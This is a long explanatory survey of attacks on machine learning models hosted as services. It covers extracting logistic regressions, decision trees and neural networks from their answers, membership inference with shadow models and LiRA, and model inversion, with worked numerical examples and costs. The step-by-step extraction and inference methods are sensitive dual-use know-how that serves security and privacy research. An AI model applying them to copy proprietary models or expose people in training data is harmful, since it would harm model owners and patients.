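# What machine learning models reveal about their internals and training data when third parties host them

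## Who can see what when a model runs on someone else's servers

A machine learning model is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers called parameters, or weights. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets these numbers by adjusting them until the program's outputs fit a collection of examples, such as patient records with their diagnoses or a large part of the public web. Instead of running a model themselves, many organisations use model as a service, in which they send inputs to a server, usually for a fee, and get outputs back without receiving the model.

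Companies that sell access to a hosted model assume that customers get only its answers. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) pointed out a tension in this arrangement in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, because anyone may be able to query a model whose parameters and training data the owner considers confidential. The answers depend on the parameters, which depend on the training examples, so a long enough series of answers carries some information about both. How much it carries, and who can collect it, depends on how the model is hosted.

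### A hospital and its model

Suppose a hospital trains a model on the records of 10,000 former patients. A clinic enters a new patient's age, temperature and blood values, and the model returns a likely diagnosis. The hospital does not want to run a data centre, so it uploads the finished model to a cloud company's servers and charges clinics for each query.

The hospital is the model owner. It has the parameters and the records and wants to keep both private. The 10,000 patients have no accounts and observe nothing. They want the contents of their records kept private, and some would also want to hide that their records were included at all. The cloud company is the host. It stores the model file, receives every query and sends back every answer. Whatever its contract permits, its machines must work with the parameters to compute an answer. It also has its own secrets, such as how it runs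 and secures its machines.

The clinics see their own queries, the answers and whatever documentation the hospital publishes. They also have data to protect, since each query describes one of their patients. The host's other customers, who may have nothing to do with medicine, should see none of this, but their programs may run on the same physical computers as the hospital's model. They also want their own data kept private from others using those computers.

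None of these parties is an attacker by definition. *Unraveling Attacks in Machine Learning-based IoT Ecosystems* (2024) notes that adversaries may use the same interface as normal consumers, so the hospital would have trouble telling a malicious clinic from a busy one. Attackers can also pool their efforts. Duddu, He and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe an attacker who sends many queries to find an input that fools the model, and who would normally discard every answer except the successful one. A second attacker who wants to build a copy of the model could buy the discarded answers.

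### Two meanings of "hosted"

People use "hosted model" for two arrangements that expose different information. In the first, the owner serves its own model to outside users, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. These users have black-box access, meaning that they can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the parameters or the code, so any information that leaks to them does so through the outputs.

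In the other arrangement, the owner gives its model to a host, as the hospital does. The clinics still have only black-box access, but the host has the model file, and limiting what the model's answers reveal doesn't limit what the host can see in that file. Both arrangements apply to an owner that serves its own model from rented computers.

With the prediction services of 2016, a customer uploaded a data set, and the provider trained a model and kept it on its own machines. Tramèr and colleagues recorded that Amazon and Google did not let customers download the trained model. A hospital using either service would have had only black-box access to a model trained on its own records.

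In guidance issued in 2016, the US Department of Health and Human Services said that HIPAA, the US health privacy law, covers cloud companies that store patient records. The department rejected the comparison with internet providers that only transmit data. According to the National Law Review, it reasoned that a company storing records has ongoing and routine access to them. The law firm ZwillGen (2016) noted that HIPAA applies even if the company holds only encrypted records and has no key.

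That guidance concerns patient records. A trained model is a file of numbers computed from records, and the usual guarantees for data fit it less well. *Privacy and Security Implications of Cloud-Based AI Services* (Luqman, Mahesh and Chattopadhyay, 2024) catalogued the guarantees of seven large cloud providers and found that the protections for models relied on definitions written for data. Those definitions cover data at rest (on a disk), in transit (on a network) and in use (while a processor works on it). Encryption handles the first two. Data in use is harder to protect, and providers mostly do so with hardware that isolates the computation from the rest of the machine. None of these measures prevents leaks through the model's answers, because the service deliberately sends those to the customer.

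### What the secrets are worth

A fee per query earns money only while querying is the cheapest way to get the answers. In 2016, according to Tramèr and colleagues, Google charged at least $0.50 per 1,000 queries, and BigML, a smaller prediction service, charged between $0.10 and $5. If 10,000 queries were enough to build a working copy, a clinic would pay between $1 and $50 once and no query fees after that. The model's owner spends far more. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) cites a Google model that cost $61,000 in hardware for every training run, and adds that finding a good design often costs more than the final run.

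Spam filters and fraud detectors rely partly on secrecy, because they become much less useful once spammers and fraudsters can work out what they let through. Banks also worry about trade secrets. *A Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Distributed Computing Environments* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that a copied credit-scoring model could reveal a bank's lending criteria to a competitor.

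Medical privacy differs from the other stakes because a breach harms people who are not party to the deal. The US standards institute NIST (2025) gives the example of a study of patients with a rare disease. If the hospital had trained its model only on such patients, anyone who learned that a neighbour's record was among the 10,000 would have learned the neighbour's diagnosis without reading the record.

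### What comes back from a query

Services differ a good deal in how much they return. Take one patient, and a model that chooses among four diagnoses. Here is the same answer in six forms, from the richest to the poorest, with invented numbers:

| Form of the answer | What the clinic receives |
|---|---|
| Explanation | The diagnosis, plus how strongly each input pushed towards it: white cell count +0.6, temperature +0.3, age −0.1 |
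| Logits (raw scores) | Pneumonia 3, bronchitis 1, tuberculosis 0, sarcoidosis −1 |
| All probabilities | Pneumonia 83%, bronchitis 11%, tuberculosis 4%, sarcoidosis 2% |
| Top few probabilities | Pneumonia 83%, bronchitis 11% |
| Label and its probability | Pneumonia 83% |
| Label only | Pneumonia |

The probabilities, also called confidence values, are computed from the logits with a fixed formula. If *z*ᵢ is the logit for diagnosis *i*, its probability is e^*z*ᵢ divided by the sum of e^*z*ⱼ over all diagnoses *j*. Adding 5 to every logit would leave every probability unchanged, so the logits contain slightly more information than the probabilities. An explanation can contain even more. One common kind is a gradient, which measures how much the score would change if each input changed a little, so it also describes how the model would score similar patients.

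Jagielski and colleagues ranked levels of access to a model's output, from the label alone up to the logits, and expected attackers to generally do better at each higher level. At the time of the 2016 study, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML were all high on that scale because their services returned high-precision confidence values.

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary before each one. Most users see only the text. Some services also return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens, but the best-known models have been providing less of this information. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tracks the change across releases. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 returned up to 20 alternatives per token, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return at most 5, and only in some configurations.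 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro returned log probabilities, but Gemini 3.0 Pro, released in November 2025, does not. Anthropic's Claude has never returned them.

Access to token probabilities varies across the wider market. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tested endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes queries on to many hosts, and found that 164 of the 710 that responded (23%) supplied token probabilities, with 5, 8 or 20 alternative tokens depending on the provider. NIST lists less detailed outputs among the measures that can weaken some attacks, but warns that such limits may interfere with legitimate uses. For instance, researchers who use the probabilities to estimate a model's certainty need another method when a host withholds them.

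### Four things an attacker might be after

Model extraction means building a copy of a model, or recovering some of its parameters, from its answers to queries. *JudgeStealer* (2026) separates the two aims: one attacker wants a model that behaves like the original, and another wants parts of the original itself, such as weights or details of the design. Jagielski and colleagues explain why queries can't recover the exact parameters of many neural networks. In the common type of network they studied, if you double the weights on everything coming into one unit and halve the weights on everything going out, every output stays the same, so no series of queries could tell the two versions apart. At best, an attacker can get a model that gives the same output as the original on every possible input.

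The remaining three attacks go after the training data, and they differ in what the attacker starts with and ends up with.

In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and tries to learn only whether it was in the training data. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) define this as a game in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*. A referee trains a model, then flips a coin to decide whether to show the attacker a record from the training set or a fresh one from the same population. The attacker can query the model and has to guess which kind of record it is.

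Model inversion starts from a class and reconstructs an input typical of it. Applied to the hospital's model, it might produce the age and blood values of a characteristic pneumonia patient, who may resemble no one in particular. It is more worrying with face recognition, because each class is usually one person and a typical input shows that person's face. The term's meaning varies between papers. It first referred to inferring people's genetic traits from a model that predicted their response to drugs, according to *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks* (2026). Duddu and colleagues would call that attribute inference. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Inversion Attacks*, also use the term for the reconstruction of training examples. Carlini and colleagues limit it to reconstructing typical inputs, which keeps model inversion distinct from the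 last of the four.

Training data extraction gets a model to output particular text or images from its training data. An attacker might supply just the opening words of a document and get back the rest. This works only if the model has memorised the text or image, that is, stored it in its parameters well enough to reproduce it.

One attack can also help with another. Someone who has extracted a good copy of a model can inspect its parameters and prepare other attacks on the copy without the host seeing the queries. Someone trying to extract training data from a language model can use membership inference to separate real training data in the output from text the model made up.

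### When is a copy a good copy?

How to judge a copy of a model depends on what the copy is for. Suppose a hospital's model diagnoses 1,000 test patients and gets 900 right. A copy that gives the same answer as the original every time, including the 100 mistakes, has 90% accuracy and 100% fidelity, which is the share of answers that match the original's. A second copy that gets all 1,000 right has 100% accuracy but only 90% fidelity, because it disagrees with the original on the 100 patients the original got wrong.

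A clinic that wanted free diagnoses would take the second copy. A fraudster who wanted to practice on a copy of an insurer's filter before trying the real one would want high fidelity, because the fraudster hopes to exploit the original's mistakes.

A fidelity figure also means little unless the reader knows which inputs it was measured on. Tramèr and colleagues measured agreement both on inputs resembling the training data and on inputs drawn at random from everything the model would accept. A copy can match the original on ordinary patients but disagree with it on a 140-year-old with a normal temperature. That disagreement wouldn't matter for most purposes, but it might matter to an attacker looking for odd inputs that fool the original.

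### When is a membership test a good test?

Membership tests can miss members or wrongly flag non-members, and a single overall score doesn't distinguish between these errors. For example, an attacker might have the records of all 100,000 people in a region, including the hospital's 10,000 training patients. A first test flags 20% of the training patients (its true positive rate) and 5% of everyone else (its false positive rate). That is 2,000 members and 4,500 non-members, so more than two-thirds of the flags are wrong, and a flagged person can reasonably dismiss the result.

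A second test flags only 2% of members and 0.01% of non-members, which comes to 200 members and 9 non-members. It misses nearly all members, but about 96% of those it flags are members.

When both are scored on equal numbers of members and non-members, a common way of reporting such tests, the first is right 57.5% of the time and the second 51%, barely better than chance. That ranking is backwards for anyone worried about exposure. Carlini and colleagues give a more extreme example. One attack identifies a known 0.1% of users perfectly and guesses at random on the rest, while another is right 50.05% of the time on every user. Their average scores are identical, but the first attack is a serious breach for the people it identifies and the second attack is practically useless. The researchers therefore recommend reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%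 or 0.001%.

Even when a test has a low false positive rate, a large share of the people it flags can be false positives if the population is large. If the same 10,000 patients were part of a population of a million, the second test would still flag 200 of them, but it would also flag 99 people who had never been patients at the hospital, so about a third of those flagged would be false positives.

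## Recovering decision rules from Amazon's and BigML's prediction services

Amazon's prediction service of 2016 used logistic regression to classify, and decision trees were the only models BigML let owners charge for. Tramèr and colleagues showed that a customer could recover either of these simple models exactly from a few hundred to a few thousand answers. They attacked only models that they had trained in their own accounts, on public data sets rather than real customers' records. They told the affected companies in February 2016.

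### Solving for a logistic regression

A logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the intercept, and converts the total into a probability. With two inputs, the total is *z* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*, and the probability is *p* = 1/(1 + e^−*z*).

The conversion can also be reversed by computing *z* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), known as the log-odds, from *p*. The attacker chose *x*₁ and *x*₂, so each query gives a linear equation whose only unknowns are the weights and the intercept. A model with *d* inputs has *d* weights and one intercept, so *d* + 1 queries are enough, as long as no equation can be derived from the others.

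Suppose the hidden weights are 2 and −1 and the hidden intercept is 0.5. The attacker sends three queries:

| Query (*x*₁, *x*₂) | Probability returned | Log-odds | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.498 | *b* = 0.498 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.498 | *w*₁ + *b* = 2.498 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.498 | *w*₂ + *b* = −0.498 |

Subtracting the first equation from the other two gives *w*₁ = 2.000 and *w*₂ = −0.996. The small errors come from rounding the probabilities to three decimals. Amazon returned 16 significant digits, which makes such errors negligible.

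Tramèr and colleagues ran this attack on two-class models trained on several data sets. Each copy gave the same label as the original on every input they tested. The attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's minimum price.

The number of queries needed to extract a model depends on how many inputs it has, not on the size of its training set. A customer could therefore have a provider train a model on millions of records, extract it with a hundred queries and leave the provider to cover most of the training cost.

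Models with more than two classes have a set of weights for each class, so they have more unknowns. The researchers solved for these numerically, adjusting a candidate model on a laptop until its probabilities matched those they had collected. About one query per unknown was enough for a perfect copy. The same method worked on small neural networks with 20 hidden units, although these needed more queries. For a network with 2,225 unknowns, 2,225 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on 98.7% of test inputs, and 11,125 queries raised that to 99.96%.

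### Mapping a decision tree

A decision tree sends each input through a series of checks to a leaf, which has a label and a confidence value. Every input that reaches the same leaf gets the same answer, so an attacker has no smooth formula to solve. However, the confidence value usually differs from leaf to leaf, so the attacker can use it to tell which leaf an input has reached.

A lender's decision tree might first check the length of the loan. Loans of up to 24 months reach a leaf that returns "approve, 0.914". For longer loans, the tree checks housing and returns "approve, 0.763" for homeowners and "refuse, 0.688" for renters. The attacker knows the two inputs and their possible values, which BigML published, but knows nothing about the checks.

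The attacker starts with a random applicant, say a renter who wants a 36-month loan, and gets "refuse, 0.688". Next the attacker changes only the length of the loan. A 72-month loan gets the same answer, but a one-month loan gets "approve, 0.914", so a threshold must lie between one and 36 months. The attacker repeatedly halves this interval by testing its midpoint, and after five more queries finds that the threshold is between 24 and 25 months. The attacker then goes back to 36 months, changes renter to homeowner, and gets "approve, 0.763".

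The attacker now has the full rule for the first leaf (over 24 months, and renting) and has found two more leaves. The attacker can recover the whole tree by repeating the search from each new leaf until no new answers appear.

BigML also accepted queries with some inputs left blank, which made a faster attack possible. When the tree reached a check on a missing input, it stopped and returned the label and confidence value for that point, along with the name of the missing input. An empty query to the lender's tree would therefore reveal that the first check is on the length of the loan. The attacker can then find the length at which the tree branches, submit lengths on either side of it, and see what the tree checks next. Working down from the top avoids queries about inputs that don't matter on a given path. For a tree with 318 leaves trained on tax data, this method cut the number of queries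 from 101,057 to 29,609.

With either method, the attacker may miss a threshold between leaves that share a label and a confidence value. One tree, trained on a survey about steak, had 193 leaves but only 28 distinct answers, and the first method's copy agreed with it on 92% of test inputs. Blank inputs solved the problem for this tree, and the second method's copy agreed with it on every test input.

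### What the copies cost

The attacks on the live services gave these results, and every copy matched its original on 100% of tested inputs:

| Service and data set | Queries | Time | Query fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Circles (synthetic data) | 278 | 28 seconds | $0.03 |
| Amazon, Digits (handwritten digits) | 650 | 70 seconds | $0.07 |
| Amazon, Adult (predicts income) | 1,485 | 149 seconds | $0.15 |
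| BigML, German Credit (26-leaf tree) | 1,150 | 631 seconds | Depends on the owner's price |

Most of the time went on waiting for the services to reply. Without blank inputs, the credit tree took 1,722 queries.

Extracting Amazon's models took an extra step because the service transformed the inputs before applying weights. By default, it replaced each category with zeros and ones and sorted each number into one of several bins, each with its own weight. Amazon documented only part of this process, so Tramèr and colleagues guessed the rest, tried to extract a model under each guess, and checked which copy matched the original.

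To find the edges of the bins, the researchers varied one number at a time and watched for jumps in the output. Amazon's service treated everything derived from a missing input as zero, so they could isolate an input's weight by filling in only that input and leaving the rest blank.

### Training data that came out with the rules

Amazon's service placed the bin edges so that each bin held an equal share of the training records, so the edges revealed how values were distributed in the training data. If a hospital's model had ten bins for age and the first edge was at 34, an attacker would learn that about a tenth of the patients were younger than 34. This wouldn't expose any individual patient.

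Kernel logistic regression, a less common type of model, can expose individual records. It classifies an input by comparing it with training examples stored inside the model, so an attacker who solves for all the model's unknowns also solves for those examples. Tramèr and colleagues built one that stored 20 images of handwritten digits. They collected enough answers to write 50,000 equations in 1,490 unknowns, and the solution contained images resembling the stored ones. A second model stored all 1,257 of its training images. The researchers solved for only ten, and the recovered images looked like the average of each digit. None of the prediction services offered this type of model at the time.

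Extraction also reduced the number of queries needed for model inversion. Fredrikson and colleagues had already used inversion to reconstruct a recognisable face from a face recognition model, by repeatedly adjusting an image to raise the probability the model gave to one person's name. Through a prediction service, each face took about 20,600 queries, so reconstructing the faces of all 40 people in their model would have taken about 800,000.

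Tramèr and colleagues extracted a copy of the same model with 41,216 queries, then reconstructed all 40 faces from the copy on their own computer. The copy wasn't exact, since the model had 412,160 unknowns, but the faces looked the same as those produced from the original. Extracting the model took ten hours of computing, compared with an estimated 16 hours for the direct attack on all 40 faces. The direct attack would have taken less time for someone who wanted only one face.

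### Returning only the label

The obvious defence is to stop returning confidence values. It makes extraction more expensive, but labels still show where the model changes its answer.

Suppose the logistic regression with weights 2 and −1 and intercept 0.5 returns only a label, "yes" when *z* is positive and "no" otherwise. If the attacker keeps *x*₂ at 0 and varies *x*₁, the label flips at *x*₁ = −0.25, where *z* is zero. So −0.25*w*₁ + *b* = 0, and *w*₁ is 4*b*. If *x*₁ stays at 0, the label flips at *x*₂ = 0.5, so *w*₂ is −2*b*. The weights and intercept are therefore in the ratio 4 : −2 : 1, which matches the original 2 : −1 : 0.5. Once the attacker knows which side is "yes", the copy gives the right label everywhere. The attacker still can't recover the probabilities, because multiplying all three numbers by ten would change the probabilities but not the labels.

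Locating each flip takes many queries. This method, which Lowd and Meek had published earlier, took about 2,050 queries on average for the two-class models, 50 times as many as the attack with probabilities. Tramèr and colleagues also tried training a copy on the labels and choosing each new batch of queries where the copy's predictions were least certain. With 827 queries on average, the copy gave the same label as the original on more than 99% of inputs.

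Models with more than two classes took about 100 times as many queries to copy, an average of 26,000 for over 99.9% agreement. The largest took 65,000, which would have cost $6.50 at Amazon's price of $0.0001 per prediction. Small neural networks were harder to copy. An average of 108,200 queries gave about 99% agreement on test data, and the researchers doubted that larger attacks would save money compared with paying for predictions. A fraudster trying to get past a detector may be willing to spend more than the predictions would cost. The researchers didn't test label-only attacks on decision trees.

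Rounding the probabilities is a milder defence. With two decimals, the three queries in the worked example would give weights of 1.95 and −0.98 and an intercept of 0.49, which is still close. In Tramèr and colleagues' experiments on multiclass models, rounding to four or five decimals had no effect. Rounding to two or three weakened the attack, but it still far outperformed attacks using labels alone. Rounding protected classification trees better, because it gives more leaves the same confidence value. For most trees, rounding to three or four decimals was enough to seriously disrupt the attack.

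The researchers also considered differential privacy, which limits how much any single training record can affect what a model reveals, but pointed out that it doesn't prevent extraction. For example, a training algorithm that ignores its data and sets every weight to zero protects the records perfectly, but an attacker can still recover the weights.

### Explanations that include gradients

Extraction gets much easier if a service explains its answers with gradients, which show how sensitive the output is to each input. For a logistic regression, the gradient of the probability is *p*(1 − *p*) times the weights. At (0, 0), the example model would return a probability of 0.622 and a gradient of (0.470, −0.235). Dividing the gradient by 0.622 × 0.378 gives 2 and −1, and the log-odds give the intercept. The attacker has the whole model after one query, and would need only one even if it had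 a hundred inputs. (Explanations that show customers similar training records create a different problem, since they disclose the records themselves.)

In 2019, Milli and colleagues described a theoretical method for recovering a neural network with one hidden layer from its gradients, according to *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020). Such attacks exploit a common component called a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

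For example, one hidden unit might compute 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 0.5, apply a ReLU, and contribute three times the result to the output. The unit adds (6, −3) to the gradient where the sum is positive and nothing where it is negative. The gradient therefore jumps by (6, −3) as an input crosses from the negative side to the positive side, and the ratio 6 : −3 equals the ratio of the unit's weights. The location of the jump gives the intercept on the same scale, so finding every jump recovers every unit.

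A unit with its on and off sides swapped could produce exactly the same jump, so the attacker still has to work out which side is which. Researchers call this step sign recovery.

### From one hidden layer to many

An attacker can estimate gradients from ordinary outputs, even if the service doesn't supply them. Jagielski and colleagues did this by querying two inputs a tiny distance apart and dividing the difference in output by the distance. Carlini and colleagues extended the attack to deeper networks by recovering the first layer, using it to calculate what reaches the second, and repeating this for each later layer.

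They compared this to breaking a cipher. Cryptographers expect a cipher to keep its key secret even from an attacker who can choose what it encrypts, but designers of neural networks aim for accuracy and don't usually consider such attacks. Their largest target was a handwritten-digit classifier with 100,480 parameters. Copying it took about three million queries and less than an hour, and the copy's output never differed from the original's by more than about 0.00000003. At Amazon's 2016 price, those queries would have cost about $300.

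Sign recovery was the main obstacle to extracting larger networks because its running time grew exponentially with the number of units. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) introduced a much faster method and demonstrated it on an image classifier with eight hidden layers and about 1.2 million parameters. But *Navigating the Deep* (2025) reports that earlier work had managed the other main step, finding the ratios of the weights, on at most three layers, so the 2023 demonstration seems not to have covered the full attack on all eight layers.

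Other attacks use only labels. They look for bends in the boundary between two labels, which occur where a hidden unit switches on or off. The attack in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) needed about 670,000 queries for an untrained network with only 1,029 parameters. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026), Ito, Miura and Todo carried out what they believe is the first complete label-only attack on trained deep networks. Their targets classified small images and had four or six hidden layers of 16 units each. The copies gave the same label as the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 random inputs.

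Most of these attacks require the attacker to know the network's design, which a company would normally keep secret. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement for small convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition. These networks apply the same small filter across an image, and the pattern of zeros in the recovered weights shows the filter's size and spacing. Recovering the design and parameters of one network took about 1.5 million queries and under three minutes.

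TraintoDefend, which Kurian and Aysu presented in 2025, was the first defence built specifically against exact extraction. It trains hidden units to have similar weights, which is intended to make them switch on together and blur the jumps. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that similar units can still switch at separate points. The existing attack had failed because it grouped measurements of different units as if they came from the same one. A better way of sorting the measurements recovered all the weight ratios in the first layer of six small digit classifiers, where the existing attack had recovered none.

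Rounding the outputs doesn't reliably help either. Wu and colleagues note that Noman and colleagues overcame the rounding by comparing inputs that were further apart.

### Why large commercial models are still out of reach

Commercial language models can have many billions of parameters, thousands of times more than any of these targets. Numerical precision is another obstacle. The attacks depend on measuring tiny differences between outputs, and most assume that the target calculates with 64-bit numbers, which hold about 16 significant digits. Large models often use 16-bit numbers, which hold two to three, so rounding can erase the effect of changing an input by a millionth. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), a study of recovering weights from a chip's power use, concluded partly for this reason that the polynomial-time attacks wouldn't work on its own 16-bit image models.

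Depth also makes extraction harder. In *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026), Biswas, Ojha and colleagues gave their attack privileged access to gradients and internal values, but it still recovered none of the ReLU units in the deepest hidden layer of the largest network they built.

Many language models also use a different kind of hidden unit, which multiplies two learned quantities together. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, Shi and Fu (2026) developed a method for copying these units and tested it on individual blocks from the openly available Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. When the blocks ran at high precision, the typical error in the copy's output was below 1%. In four tests at lower precision, it ranged from 0.3% to 4.6%, and none of the copies reproduced every stored weight.

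Even so, Shi and Fu say this isn't an attack on a commercial service. They fed numbers of their choice directly into a block and read the numbers that came out. A customer of a language model can only send text, which earlier layers process before it reaches the block, and sees the block's output only after later layers have transformed it. Nobody has found a way to recover the output of a block inside the model from the model's final output.

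### Commercial services from 2020 to 2022

An attacker who doesn't need the exact parameters can train a new model on a service's answers. *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested this on commercial services that recognise emotions in faces or judge whether text is positive or negative. Unlike the 2016 study, it targeted the companies' own models, whose designs the researchers didn't know.

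The copies were good but far from perfect. On one set of about 12,000 face images, the copy of Amazon's service agreed with the original about 64% of the time, and the copy of Microsoft's about 84%. Copies of the two companies' text services agreed with the originals on 84% to 92% of reviews. Amazon's low score on faces may be partly due to its use of eight emotion categories, when the data set had seven.

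Some lessons from small models didn't carry over. Choosing queries where the copy was uncertain had saved Tramèr and colleagues many queries on linear models. When Liang and colleagues tried a related strategy, selecting the most informative images, fidelity rose by less than one percentage point or fell. Starting from a model already trained on public text helped much more, raising the fidelity of one copy of Amazon's text service from 54% to 79%.

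The researchers used an archive of about 1.76 million queries and answers from 2020 to 2022 to check whether the services had become harder to copy. They found no clear trend. Between 2020 and 2021, fidelity to Microsoft's emotion service rose by 5.9 percentage points on one data set, while the service's own accuracy on that data rose by 3 points. The researchers attributed the rise in fidelity to a model update that happened to make the service easier to imitate. For Amazon's text service, fidelity fell by 2.4 points over the same period and barely changed the year after. The researchers suspected that most of the companies had added no specific defences.

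Only Google's emotion service returned descriptions instead of exact values, using five levels from "very unlikely" to "very likely". When the researchers made the other services' answers similarly coarse, fidelity fell by an average of 1.7 points for Amazon, and results were mixed for Face++, a Chinese face recognition service.

A weakness of the comparison over time is that the archive recorded only the highest confidence value for each answer. The researchers divided the remaining probability equally among the other classes, so their copies learned from less information than most of these services gave customers at the time.

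## Testing whether a record was in the training data, from Google's classifiers to commercial language models

Copying a model's decision rule usually reveals little about any one person in its training data. Membership inference targets individuals by testing whether a given record was in that data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2017) carried out the first such attack on machine learning models in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. Their targets included models built with Google's and Amazon's prediction services.

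The attack works because models often respond differently to records they were trained on. A hospital's model might give pneumonia a 97% probability for a patient in its training data and 80% for a similar new patient. But an attacker who gets 88% for a patient can't tell whether that patient was in the training data without examples of both groups.

### Shadow models

Shokri and colleagues got those examples by training their own models, which they called shadow models. The attacker collects records similar to the hidden ones and uploads half of them to the same prediction service, which trains a model on them. The attacker then queries this model with both halves, labelling its answers "in" for the uploaded records and "out" for the others. A few dozen shadow models yield many thousands of labelled answers.

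The attacker then trains an ordinary classifier to tell the two kinds of answer apart. It takes the full list of probabilities as input and outputs "in" or "out". The researchers trained a separate classifier for each true class, because typical answers can differ considerably between diagnoses. Finally, the attacker sends the target record to the real model and passes the answer to the classifier.

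An attacker who trains models on the same service as the target doesn't need to know how the target works. Google's service had no settings and didn't disclose what type of model it built, but it built models from the attacker's data the same way it had from the owner's. The researchers also used Google's service to train some of the classifiers that attacked its models.

The attacker also needs records to train the shadow models on. Shokri and colleagues tried several sources. In one experiment they knew only how common each value was in the population, and built artificial records by drawing each value independently. In another they had no outside information and used the target model to make the records. They started from a random record, changed some of its values, and kept the changes that raised the model's probability for a chosen class. Each finished record took 156 queries on average,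 so the 30,000 records took about 4.7 million. At Google's minimum price in 2016, those queries would have cost about $2,300.

### Shoppers and hospital patients

The main experiments used shopping histories from a public data science contest. Each record listed which of 600 products a customer had bought. The researchers sorted the customers into as many as 100 shopping styles and trained each model on 10,000 customers' records to predict a customer's style. They then tested the attack on equal numbers of members and non-members, so random guessing would be right half the time.

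In the first version of the paper, the attack's median precision across the 100 styles was 94% for the model from Google's service and 74% for the model from Amazon's service at its default settings. Precision is the share of flagged records that are members. The attack also found nearly all the members.

The attack was weaker but still effective with artificial records. Against Google's model, overall precision was 93.5% with real shopping records, 79.5% with records built from population statistics and about 90% with records made by querying the target. The last method found only 53% of members, compared with 99% for the other two. It also failed on some rare shopping styles, because the target model's training data included too few of those customers to guide the search.

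The final version of the paper added a test on records that Texas had published of hospital stays from 2006 to 2009, which included diagnoses, causes of injury, age, race and length of stay. The researchers had Google's service train a model to predict each patient's main procedure, and their attack was more than 70% accurate. They didn't try to identify any patients.

### The role of overfitting

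A model overfits when it does much better on its training data than on new data, because it has picked up details that apply only to the records it saw. The gap between the two accuracies gives a rough guide to how well the attack worked on Google's models:

| Data set | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on new data | Attack precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (predicts income) | 84.8% | 84.2% | 50.3% |
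| Handwritten digits | 98.4% | 92.8% | 51.7% |
| Shopping, 2 styles | 99.9% | 98.4% | 50.5% |
| Shopping, 10 styles | 99.9% | 86.6% | 55.0% |
| Shopping, 20 styles | 100% | 78.1% | 59.0% |
| Shopping, 50 styles | 100% | 69.3% | 86.0% |
| Shopping, 100 styles | 99.9% | 65.9% | 93.5% |

The attack failed against the income model, which barely overfitted. That model also had only two classes, so each output amounted to a single number. A model with 100 classes has to learn finer details about its customers, and its outputs give the attacker more numbers to work with.

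Shokri and colleagues concluded that how much a model leaks about its training data depends on the type of model as well as on overfitting. When they let Amazon's service make up to 100 passes over the shopping data, the model classified every training record correctly but only 50.4% of new ones. Google's model had a smaller gap between training and test accuracy but leaked more.

"Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models" treats the link between overfitting and leaks as partly good news, since preventing overfitting makes a model more useful as well as more private. It also suggests that services like Google's should warn customers about leaks and consider them when choosing a model.

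### What the average left out

The researchers measured the 93.5% precision on equal numbers of members and non-members. That precision and the share of members found imply that the attack wrongly flagged about 7% of non-members. At that rate, if an attacker tested a million people, 10,000 of whom were customers in the training data, only about 13% of those flagged would be members.

Carlini and colleagues found that one popular attack did even worse at identifying members. The attack flags every record on which the model has a low loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct label. They tested it on an image classifier trained on 25,000 pictures, with another 25,000 as non-members, and the attack was right 60% of the time.

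Nearly all of that success came from spotting non-members. The attack was right about all of the 1% of pictures with the highest loss, the strongest evidence of non-membership, but only 48% of the 1% with the lowest loss. When it was allowed to wrongly label only 0.1% of non-members as members, it found no members.

Records with low loss include both members of the training data and non-members that are easy to classify. Any competent model, for example, will be confident about a clear picture of a horse, whether or not that picture was in its training data.

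### LiRA, a test fitted to each record

Carlini and colleagues designed the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) to account for how difficult each record is. LiRA uses shadow models to estimate the target model's output for each record with and without that record in the training data.

The attacker trains many shadow models on random subsets of similar data, so that only some include the record. Each shadow model gives a probability *p* for the record's correct label. The attacker converts *p* to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which also helps with extracting a logistic regression. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) explains that this conversion turns probabilities bunched near 100% into scores that roughly follow a bell curve.

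The attacker fits one bell curve to the scores from the "in" models and another to the scores from the "out" models. Each curve needs only a centre and a spread. The attacker then queries the target and divides the height of the "in" curve at the target's score by the height of the "out" curve at the same score. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test with the same false positive rate can correctly identify a larger share of training records than one based on the true likelihood ratio. LiRA approximates that ratio using a single score and the two fitted curves.

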